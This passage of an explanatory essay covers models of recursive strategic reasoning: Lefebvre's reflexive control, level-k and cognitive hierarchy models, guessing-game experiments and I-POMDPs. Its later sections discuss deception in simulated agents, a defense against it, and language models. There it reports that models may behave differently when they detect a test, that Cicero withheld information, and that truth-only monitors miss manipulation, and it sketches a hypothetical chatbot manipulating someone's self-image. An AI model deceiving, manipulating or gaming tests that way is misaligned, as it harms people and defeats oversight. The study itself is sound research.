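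The derivation also leaves room for adjustment, because a theorist who already knew the figure of 0.62 could choose the assumption that produced it. The derivation assumes that people expect the world's pressure to match their own readiness. It seems at least as natural to assume that they correctly expect equal pressure both ways, in which case x2 = 1/2 and the prediction is 2/3 instead of 0.618.

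Adams-Webber's experiments on people with a fixed intention are better evidence, because the same assumption about x2 must yield a different number. Positive intentions produced positive adjectives with a frequency of 0.67, and negative intentions with a frequency of 0.5, as the model predicts. The prediction for positive intentions would have been 3/4 if x2 were 1/2. One of the two publications appeared in 1983, before Lefebvre derived the golden section, and the other in 1997. Adams-Webber had also helped develop the model, so a replication by someone with no stake in it would be valuable.

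A collection published in 1990 contained thirteen evaluations of the model, most of them favorable, though some contributors proposed changes. The contributors included the game theorist Anatol Rapoport and the psychologists William Batchelder and Robert Zajonc, whose exposure experiments Lefebvre had reanalyzed. But Adams-Webber and Victorina Lefebvre, who had both published with Lefebvre, also wrote evaluations, so the number of favorable ones is a poor measure of independent opinion. The mathematical psychologist James Townsend had reviewed *Algebra of Conscience* in 1983, and his 1990 essay discussed the scientific acceptance of Lefebvre's ideas in psychology.

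Even if the 62% figure were perfectly reliable, it would not measure depth of reasoning, because a person judging an acquaintance has no opponent to outthink. Measuring depth requires a task in which each added layer of "I think that you think" leads to a different answer.

### The guessing game

One such task is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to 2/3 of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. Someone who expects the others to guess 33 will guess 22, and so on down toward 0. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

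A level-k model uses this sequence to explain what people do. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, and a player at each higher level best-responds to players one level below. Level-0 guesses average 50, so level-1 players guess 33, level-2 players 22 and level-3 players 15.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this version in groups of 15 to 18 for four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. The average guess in the first round was 36.73, so the best guess was about 25. Nobody chose 0, which would have lost. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and at most a tenth corresponded to level 3 or higher. When Nagel changed the fraction to 1/2 for other groups, their guesses were lower, as the model predicts.

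A person's depth of reasoning can be inferred from a guess only if the starting point is known. With a fraction of 1/2, for example, a guess of 12.5 is two steps from 50 but three from 100. Nagel could test the starting point because she had also run sessions with a fraction of 4/3. In that game, a person who starts from 100 stays there at every step, yet the first guesses clustered at lower numbers, consistent with a start at 50. The starting point is less obvious in other games. Novikov and colleagues cite work in which a better description of level-0 players, who may look for fair or safe outcomes, for example, greatly improved predictions of human behavior.

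Nagel found that two steps remained the most common depth of reasoning in every round, even though the average guess fell from round to round. She measured each guess from the average of the previous round, which players had seen on the blackboard, so a guess of 8 in the fourth round did not imply five steps of reasoning. By this measure, 31% of the players took two steps in the second round and 48% did in the fourth. Most players corrected their last mistake, aiming lower relative to the previous average if they had been too high and higher if they had been too low.

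### The cognitive hierarchy model

It is odd for a level-2 player to believe that everyone else is at level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced this belief with a mixture of all lower levels. They assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the mean depth. Players know the relative shares of the levels below their own and ignore the possibility that anyone reasons as deeply as they do.

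If τ is 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player who considers only these two groups expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and 2/3 of this is about 27. The two models then diverge:

| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy | Share of players in the cognitive hierarchy |
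|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33% |
| 2 | 22 | 27 | 25% |
| 3 | 15 | 24 | 13% |

Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to 24 data sets from guessing games and obtained a median τ of 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds, and the researchers recommend 1.5 as a general estimate. The model also accounts for games in which inexperienced players come close to equilibrium immediately, such as those where players decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them.

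Level-k models reportedly fit about as well overall as cognitive hierarchy models. In the first round of Nagel's experiment, few people guessed 26 to 29, the range where the cognitive hierarchy model places level-2 players, so the results favor level-k on this point. The data are better evidence of how many steps of reasoning people take than of whether they imagine one type of opponent or several.

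If level-0 and level-1 players together are exactly twice as common as level-2 players, τ must equal the golden ratio, (√5 + 1)/2 or about 1.618, which is very close to the median estimate of 1.61. Camerer and colleagues mention this in a footnote and draw no conclusion from it. They point out that other simple restrictions give other exact values, such as √2 when levels 0 and 2 are equally common, and that none is more compelling than the rest. Lefebvre's 0.618 calls for the same caution. Quadratic equations with small coefficients easily produce the golden section, so a match with it is weak evidence for the psychology behind the equation.

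A guess of 33 may come from someone who cannot think further, or from someone who can but doubts that the others will. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) write in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* that researchers typically attribute such departures from game theory to limited ability. The two-player guessing game can help separate the two explanations. In that game, 2/3 of the average is always closer to the lower number, so choosing 0 never does worse than any other choice, whatever a player thinks of the opponent. With τ at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that about 78% of players will choose 0. Experiments have found more zeros with two players than with three, but far fewer than 78%, as Camerer and colleagues acknowledge. Doubts about the opponent cannot explain this shortfall. Some people evidently fail to work out the game itself, and a low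 estimated depth of reasoning partly reflects that failure.

### Separating depth from rational choice

The psychologists Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang studied depth with games of at most three moves. In this design, which Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012), in *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*, also used, the participant is Player I and controls the first and the last move. The payoffs might be as follows:

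| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player I gets | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Player II gets | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The game begins in A. Player I either stops there or moves to B, Player II then stops or moves to C, and Player I finally stops or moves to D. A shortsighted Player II compares only B with C and moves to C, because Player II gets 2 at B and 3 at C. Player I can then move to D and get 4, so Player I should leave A. But a Player II who looks ahead expects Player I to go on to D, where Player II gets only 1, and therefore stops at B. Against this opponent, Player I should stay in A. Player I needs first-order theory of mind to expect a shortsighted opponent and second-order theory of mind to expect one who looks ahead.

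*Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning Using Empirically Informed Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision* (2012) reports that in games like this one, where both players can gain or lose together, people used first- or second-order reasoning, more often first-order. Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and D. L. Young then made the payoffs fixed-sum, so that one player's gain was always the other's loss and each cell needed only one number. Most people in these games expected the opponent to look ahead, and so reasoned at the second order. In longer games, some behavior was consistent with a third level. These results show that the lower depth in the earlier games was not a fixed limit of the human mind. But the new payoffs made the games both simpler and more competitive, so the comparison does not show which of the two raised the depth.

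A participant can predict an opponent's move correctly and still choose badly. In the example, a participant may foresee that Player II will stop at B and still leave A, ending up with 1 instead of 3. Another may wrongly expect a shortsighted opponent but choose the best move given that expectation. Zhang concludes from experiments with such games, in *Reflexive Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Games*, that depth of reasoning and the ability to turn a prediction into the best choice are separate processes. An experimenter who looks only at final moves can easily mistake poor choices for shallow reasoning.

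Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, fitted I-POMDPs to the data from the longer fixed-sum games, using separate parameters for how often people choose a worse action and how much they learn from the opponent's moves. The participants believed that they were playing a person, but the experimenters had fixed the opponent's depth of reasoning. Participants learned very slowly. If a move is four times as likely from one type of opponent as from another, an ideal learner would multiply the odds between the two types by 4. The estimate for people who faced an opponent looking one step ahead implies that they multiplied the odds by only about 1.07.

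Qu and colleagues also tried a model that doesn't represent the opponent's mind and forecasts the next move from the frequency of past ones. Its squared errors in predicting how often people chose correctly were about nine times those of the best-fitting I-POMDP, for both shortsighted opponents and the deepest ones. But for shortsighted opponents, even a model of purely random choice beat the frequency model and came fairly close to the I-POMDP, so the comparison is informative mainly for the deepest opponents. A good fit to a group's average choices also doesn't establish how any individual reasons. The 2012 study that fitted I-POMDPs to the shorter games explicitly makes no claim of cognitive plausibility.

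In other games, people use much less recursive reasoning. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* reports that many children and adults appeared to use theory of mind in this game, but that the analysis also often classified players as merely reacting to the previous round. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on people's first choices in more than 2,400 different matrix games. They found that the networks predicted these choices better than existing theories did, and that people's reasoning depends on the game. An average depth of 1.5 is therefore useful for predicting how people will play a new game, even though it describes any particular person poorly.

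### Lefebvre's formula against level-k models

No published experiment seems to have compared Lefebvre's choice formula with a level-k model on the same data. Lefebvre and his colleagues had people play games against machines in the 1960s, long before the formula existed. The usual tasks do not allow a comparison. In the guessing game, people can name any number from 0 to 100, and the formula does not apply because there is no positive or negative pole. Judging an acquaintance involves no payoffs and no other player, so there is no best response for a level-k model to calculate.

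The prisoner's dilemma would suit both kinds of model. Each of two players gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so every player from level 1 upward defects. Level-0 players cooperate half the time, so a cognitive hierarchy model with a mean depth of 1.5 predicts 11% cooperation.

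Cooperation is the natural choice for the positive option in Lefebvre's formula. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber allow x1 to be that option's share of the total utility. Against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth 1.5 on average and defecting 3, so x1 is 1/3. With x2 and x3 equal to X1, as in the derivation of the golden section, the formula predicts 50% cooperation. People may also cooperate because they care about their partner, so a result near 50% would not be enough to confirm the formula. The experimenter would have to vary the payoffs, calculate x1 for each version beforehand, and check whether cooperation changes as the formula predicts.

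## What the models explain about deceptive and manipulative AI

In the 1960s, Lefebvre and his colleagues had people play games against a program that set a trap for them. In the typical design, as Lefebvre and Adams-Webber describe it, the program first played so that one way of responding kept working, and the player made a habit of it. The program then suddenly changed its tactics so that the habit lost. Players dropped the habit abruptly rather than gradually, often suddenly realizing that their opponent had deliberately misled them in the first phase.

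Lefebvre and Adams-Webber summarize these experiments without giving sample sizes. An abrupt change also does not by itself show that a player was thinking about the opponent, since someone who tries something new after three losses in a row changes abruptly too. A stricter experiment would include players who believe they are playing against a random device. If they dropped the habit just as suddenly, the change could be explained without any realization about an opponent.

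Ordinary probability updating can also produce the jump. Suppose a player gives odds of 1 to 99 that the program is setting a trap. In the first phase, a friendly program would make the same moves as one setting a trap, so the odds stay the same. After the change, suppose each move is ten times as likely to come from a program setting a trap as from a friendly one. The odds become 10 to 99, then 100 to 99, then 1,000 to 99, so three moves raise the probability of a trap from 1% to 91%. But this works only if the player considered a trap possible from the start, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A deeper reasoner can exploit this weakness in a shallower one.

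### Lying to an opponent of limited depth

In 1944 the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary, the Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Yet according to standard game theory, messages between enemies should achieve nothing if sending them doesn't affect the payoffs. Suppose the attacker at the two passes can announce a route in this way. If the announcement contained any information, the defender would use it, and the attacker would do better to make it uninformative. In equilibrium the defender therefore ignores it and holds the north with probability 0.6, and the attacker gets 1.2 on average.

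The economist Vincent Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains such successes with a game that has the same structure as the two passes, with Calais corresponding to the northern pass. Some of his players reason in a fixed number of steps, starting from the literal meaning of the message. The simplest defender believes it. An attacker who reasons one step further lies, a defender who expects the lie does the opposite of what the message suggests, and an attacker who expects that tells the truth. However many steps these defenders take, they either believe the message or invert it. These attackers all go north, the more valuable pass, and differ only in what they announce.

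Crawford adds sophisticated players, who know how common each type is. Suppose half of the defenders are believers, 20% are inverters and 30% are sophisticated. A sophisticated attacker does best to fool the believers, and can do so in two ways:

- Announce the south and go north. This is worth 3 but works only against believers, so it yields 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.
- Announce the north and go south. This is worth 2 but works against believers and sophisticated defenders, so it yields 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

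Sophisticated defenders hold the north even though they know the announcement may be a lie. Truthful attackers also announce the north, and a defender loses 3 by failing to stop one of them but only 2 by failing to stop a sophisticated attacker in the south. Holding the north therefore loses less on average as long as sophisticated attackers are less than 1.5 times as common as truthful ones. This explains the puzzle of why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and land at Calais, the better prize. With 60% believers and 20% sophisticated defenders, though, attacking the north would yield 1.8, and the attacker should go there. If sophisticated players are common on both sides, the gain from lying disappears and the attacker's average payoff returns to 1.2.

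A true message can also mislead. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which the general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. The fleeing Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff and walks into the trap. Crawford suggests that Cao Cao reasoned at level 2 and Kongming at level 3. If Cao Cao had taken the fires at face value, he would have avoided the ambush, so a deceiver needs to know how deeply the target reasons even to choose between lying and telling the truth.

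Crawford also reviews an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer that measured how credulous people are. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message from 1 to 5, and a receiver then chose a number. The receiver wanted to match the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a higher one. When the sender wanted a choice 2 above the true number, the receiver should have ignored the message and chosen 3 every time. Senders exaggerated, but their messages still rose with the true number, and receivers trusted the messages more than they should have. A level-k model that starts from honest senders and credulous receivers accounts for the behavior of both senders and receivers.

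### Deception without a deceptive goal

Crawford's players deceive with a single message, but in an I-POMDP, where agents hold probabilities over each other's models, any action can serve as a message. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer who walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller who knows the distance to each fruit watches, infers what the buyer likes, and sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer must buy one of the two fruits. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

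Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9 and the apple at 1, and the orange is 8 steps away and the apple 2. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 9 − 8 = 1. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 8 to this buyer and charges 8 for it, so the buyer gains another 1. A buyer who models the seller takes the apple instead and loses 1. If the seller maximizes expected revenue and assumes that buyers always take the better deal, it now charges 4.5 for the orange. The buyer gains 4.5 in the second round and 3.5 overall, compared with 2 for the honest choice.

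Alon and colleagues stress that this buyer's deception, which nobody programmed, comes from combining a model of the seller with payoffs that conflict with the seller's. A seller that reasons one layer deeper is skeptical of the buyer's choice because it models the bluff. When the apple is so close that taking it is no evidence of the buyer's preference, this seller ignores the choice and charges the same for both fruits. A buyer that reasons even deeper has few new ways to deceive this seller, so in this game most of the benefit of depth comes from the first layers.

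But the naive seller never discovers the bluff, because no buyer in its model would bluff. Giving every agent one more layer wouldn't solve the problem, since there can always be a deeper opponent. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) instead lets a shallow agent notice that something is wrong without understanding what.

They tested the idea in a 12-round game. In each round a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks the sender either bargains or makes random offers. A bargaining sender starts near zero and raises its offer after a refusal, up to some limit, so the receiver gains by refusing. The receiver gains nothing by refusing a random sender, so it accepts whatever that sender offers.

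A deeper sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then cuts them sharply. Since a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, a long run of low offers does not count against that conclusion. In the simulations, the receiver believed this throughout the game, while the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

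The defense, called the ℵ-mechanism (aleph-mechanism), compares the game so far with simulated games against each kind of sender the receiver can model. One check compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repeated offers compress better than random ones, which exposes a sender that only pretends to be random. Another check tests whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the simulated range. The receiver permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. If none remains, it concludes that it faces an opponent it cannot model and refuses every further offer.

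Refusing hurts both sides, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will predict the refusal and try to avoid triggering it. In the new simulations, the deceptive sender still posed as a random one, but it had to vary its offers and make its payments more like a random sender's. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

That ratio makes the defense look somewhat better than it is, because the ratio can fall even when both sides earn less. Some settings of the two checks cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. Strict settings also led the receiver to break off games with senders whose offers really were random. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes a related problem in which overly cautious simulated agents mistook an honest partner's behavior for trickery and did worse as a result.

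The ℵ-mechanism may explain the Soviet players' behavior. An agent that uses it keeps a habit while its model fits and drops the habit all at once when the model fails. In its basic form, though, the mechanism reacts to earnings that are too high as well as too low. If the players worked the same way, they would also have dropped a habit when the program suddenly began paying more. An experimenter could test this.

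In his later work, Gmytrasiewicz instead includes the possibility of deception in the agent's model. According to UIC Engineering's *Modeling deception*, a news item from his university that reports no results, his agents weigh a message against their own observations and what they know about the speaker's sincerity. They can plan for deception as well as guard against it.

A message can mislead even someone who discounts it. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the defender is holding the north, and a stranger then says that the defender is there. The attacker thinks the stranger is honest with probability 0.8 and otherwise would say "north" regardless. The message raises the attacker's probability that the defender is in the north to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.83. This is above 0.6, so the attacker goes south, as a lying stranger would want. The lie fails only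 when the attacker's probability that the stranger is honest falls below one third.

### Targets that accept a premise and targets that discount it

Economists' models of persuasion often assume a still more careful target. Little's (2023) overview restricts its formal analysis to receivers who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a speaker can manipulate even such a receiver.

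In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and can choose how to investigate, but must report the result honestly. The prosecutor's best investigation gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge knows how the investigation works, correctly concludes that a defendant with this result has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts all 60.

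The example also makes it easy to see what reflexive control assumes. The last two rows of this table extend it to a prosecutor who is free to lie:

| What the prosecutor can do | How the judge treats the report | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Provide no information | There is no report | 0% |
| Reveal the whole truth | Believes it, correctly | 30% |
| Design the investigation, but report it honestly | Allows for its design | 60% |
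| Say anything | Takes it at face value | 100% |
| Say anything | Knows that the prosecutor always wants a conviction | 0% |

The usual target of reflexive control is like a judge who takes the prosecutor's word at face value. Novikov considers this acceptance the main difference between reflexive control and economists' models of cheap talk, and models with credulous receivers the closest Western counterpart. The 60% case also fits the broader definition of reflexive control, because the prosecutor supplies the premises for the judge's decision. It is manipulation without deception, because the judge ends up with no false belief about the odds.

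Real people seem to fall between these two judges. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) describes truth-default theory, the idea that people tend to believe what they hear until something in the context makes them suspicious. The receivers in Wang, Spezio and Camerer's experiment were also too trusting, though not blindly so. Reflexive control is therefore a reasonable model of a target who is not yet suspicious, but it does not predict when suspicion will begin.

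### Depth of reasoning in language models

The agents in these simulations reason about others because their designers gave them explicit models of other agents. Large language models learn from text instead, so researchers have to infer from a model's behavior how many levels deep it reasons about others, or add those levels from outside the model.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Reasoning*, did both with GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Their program has GPT-4 predict each opponent's move, then choose its own move based on those predictions. For more depth, the program first has GPT-4 predict what each opponent expects the others to do, and so on. With three levels, this raised GPT-4's measured depth of reasoning in guessing games from 0.25 to 1.89. Readers of financial newspapers who had played such a game scored 1.91.

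This result shows that a simple outer program can give a language model more depth than it has on its own. The program supplied most of the recursion. The first level is just GPT-4's own answer, so three levels add two layers of prediction, and the measured depth rose by 1.64.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 play against four copies of itself, each trying to guess 0.8 of the average guess. Averaged over opponents that used various prompting methods, it won 16% of rounds when asked directly for a number, 40% when a prompt told it to predict the others' guesses before choosing, and 65% with the two-level version of the program. A likely reason for the rise from 40% to 65% is that the program simulated each opponent separately, using that opponent's past guesses. The rise did not come from extra depth, because both methods look one layer ahead.

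In another test, two copies divided peppers, cherries and strawberries without knowing how much the other valued each item. The copy that got more value from the deal won. The program won 59% of these negotiations on average, compared with 39% for direct answers. But telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its win rate to 54%, so modeling the opponent added less here.

Researchers disagree about whether success on such tasks shows a model of other minds or only learned patterns. In a typical test story, Anna puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Ben moves it to a cupboard, and Anna sees this through a window without Ben noticing her. The question is where Ben thinks Anna will look. A system that keeps track of who saw what will answer "the drawer". A system that has learned that the original hiding place is usually the right answer in such stories will give the same answer. If Ben does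 notice Anna at the window, the correct answer becomes "the cupboard", and the second system fails. Passing many such variations is better evidence of a model of other minds than passing one famous story, but it does not show how the system reaches its answers.

Inferring someone's beliefs is also different from using them against that person. In 2023, Alon and colleagues observed that the debate about language models mostly concerned simple inferences about mental states, not planning against an opponent who also makes inferences. Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so they may not behave as well in ordinary use as they do in an experiment.

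An AI system can behave harmfully without a model of other minds. Alon and colleagues note that game-playing systems can learn deceptive tricks by trial and error. They also mention Cicero, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its designers barred it from lying, but it could still withhold information strategically. A model of other minds would matter most in unfamiliar situations, where a learned trick is more likely to fail.

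### What Lefebvre adds and what he lacks

Reflexive control covers true premises as well as false ones, and Cicero's omissions show why this is useful. A monitor that checked only whether an AI system's statements were true would miss both Kongming's campfires and the prosecutor's investigation. To catch such cases, it would also have to check which decision the statements lead to and who benefits from that decision.

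Under Lefebvre's choice formula, an AI might also manipulate a person through their self-image. Suppose a person intends to do the right thing (x3 = 1), but the actual pressure on them to do it is weak (x1 = 0.2). If they expect a pressure of x2 = 0.5, their readiness to do it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A chatbot then persuades them that everyone around them will push them to do right, which raises x2 to 0.9. Their self-image improves from 0.5 to 0.9, but their readiness falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. RMM and I-POMDPs do not predict that reassuring people in this way makes them behave worse, so the prediction is worth testing. A positive result would support the formula but would not establish that people have the self-image it posits.

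Lefebvre's polynomials can record the nested pictures behind the buyer's bluff, but they contain no payoffs, so they cannot show that the bluff lowers the buyer's payoff by 2 in the first round and raises it by 3.5 in the second. They also provide no way to measure how deeply the target reasons, which Kongming needed to know before lighting his fires. Tarasenko's inverse task also uses no payoffs.

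Later work on reflexive control does include payoffs. Novikov describes a 2025 paper by M. I. Geraskin in which a firm's rivals pretend for one period to follow a certain rule, so that the firm comes to expect the wrong reactions from them. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Normally each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm matches every change in the other's output for a period, the other firm comes to expect this and limits its output to one third of the difference between 12 and its rival's output. The rival can then produce 6 while the target produces 2, so the rival earns 24 and the target earns 8.

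This follows the design of the 1960s experiments, in which one side teaches the other a habit and then exploits it, but adds profits. The calculation assumes that the target keeps its false belief even after the rival stops acting in line with it. The people who played against Lefebvre's program, however, abandoned their habit once it began to hurt their results.
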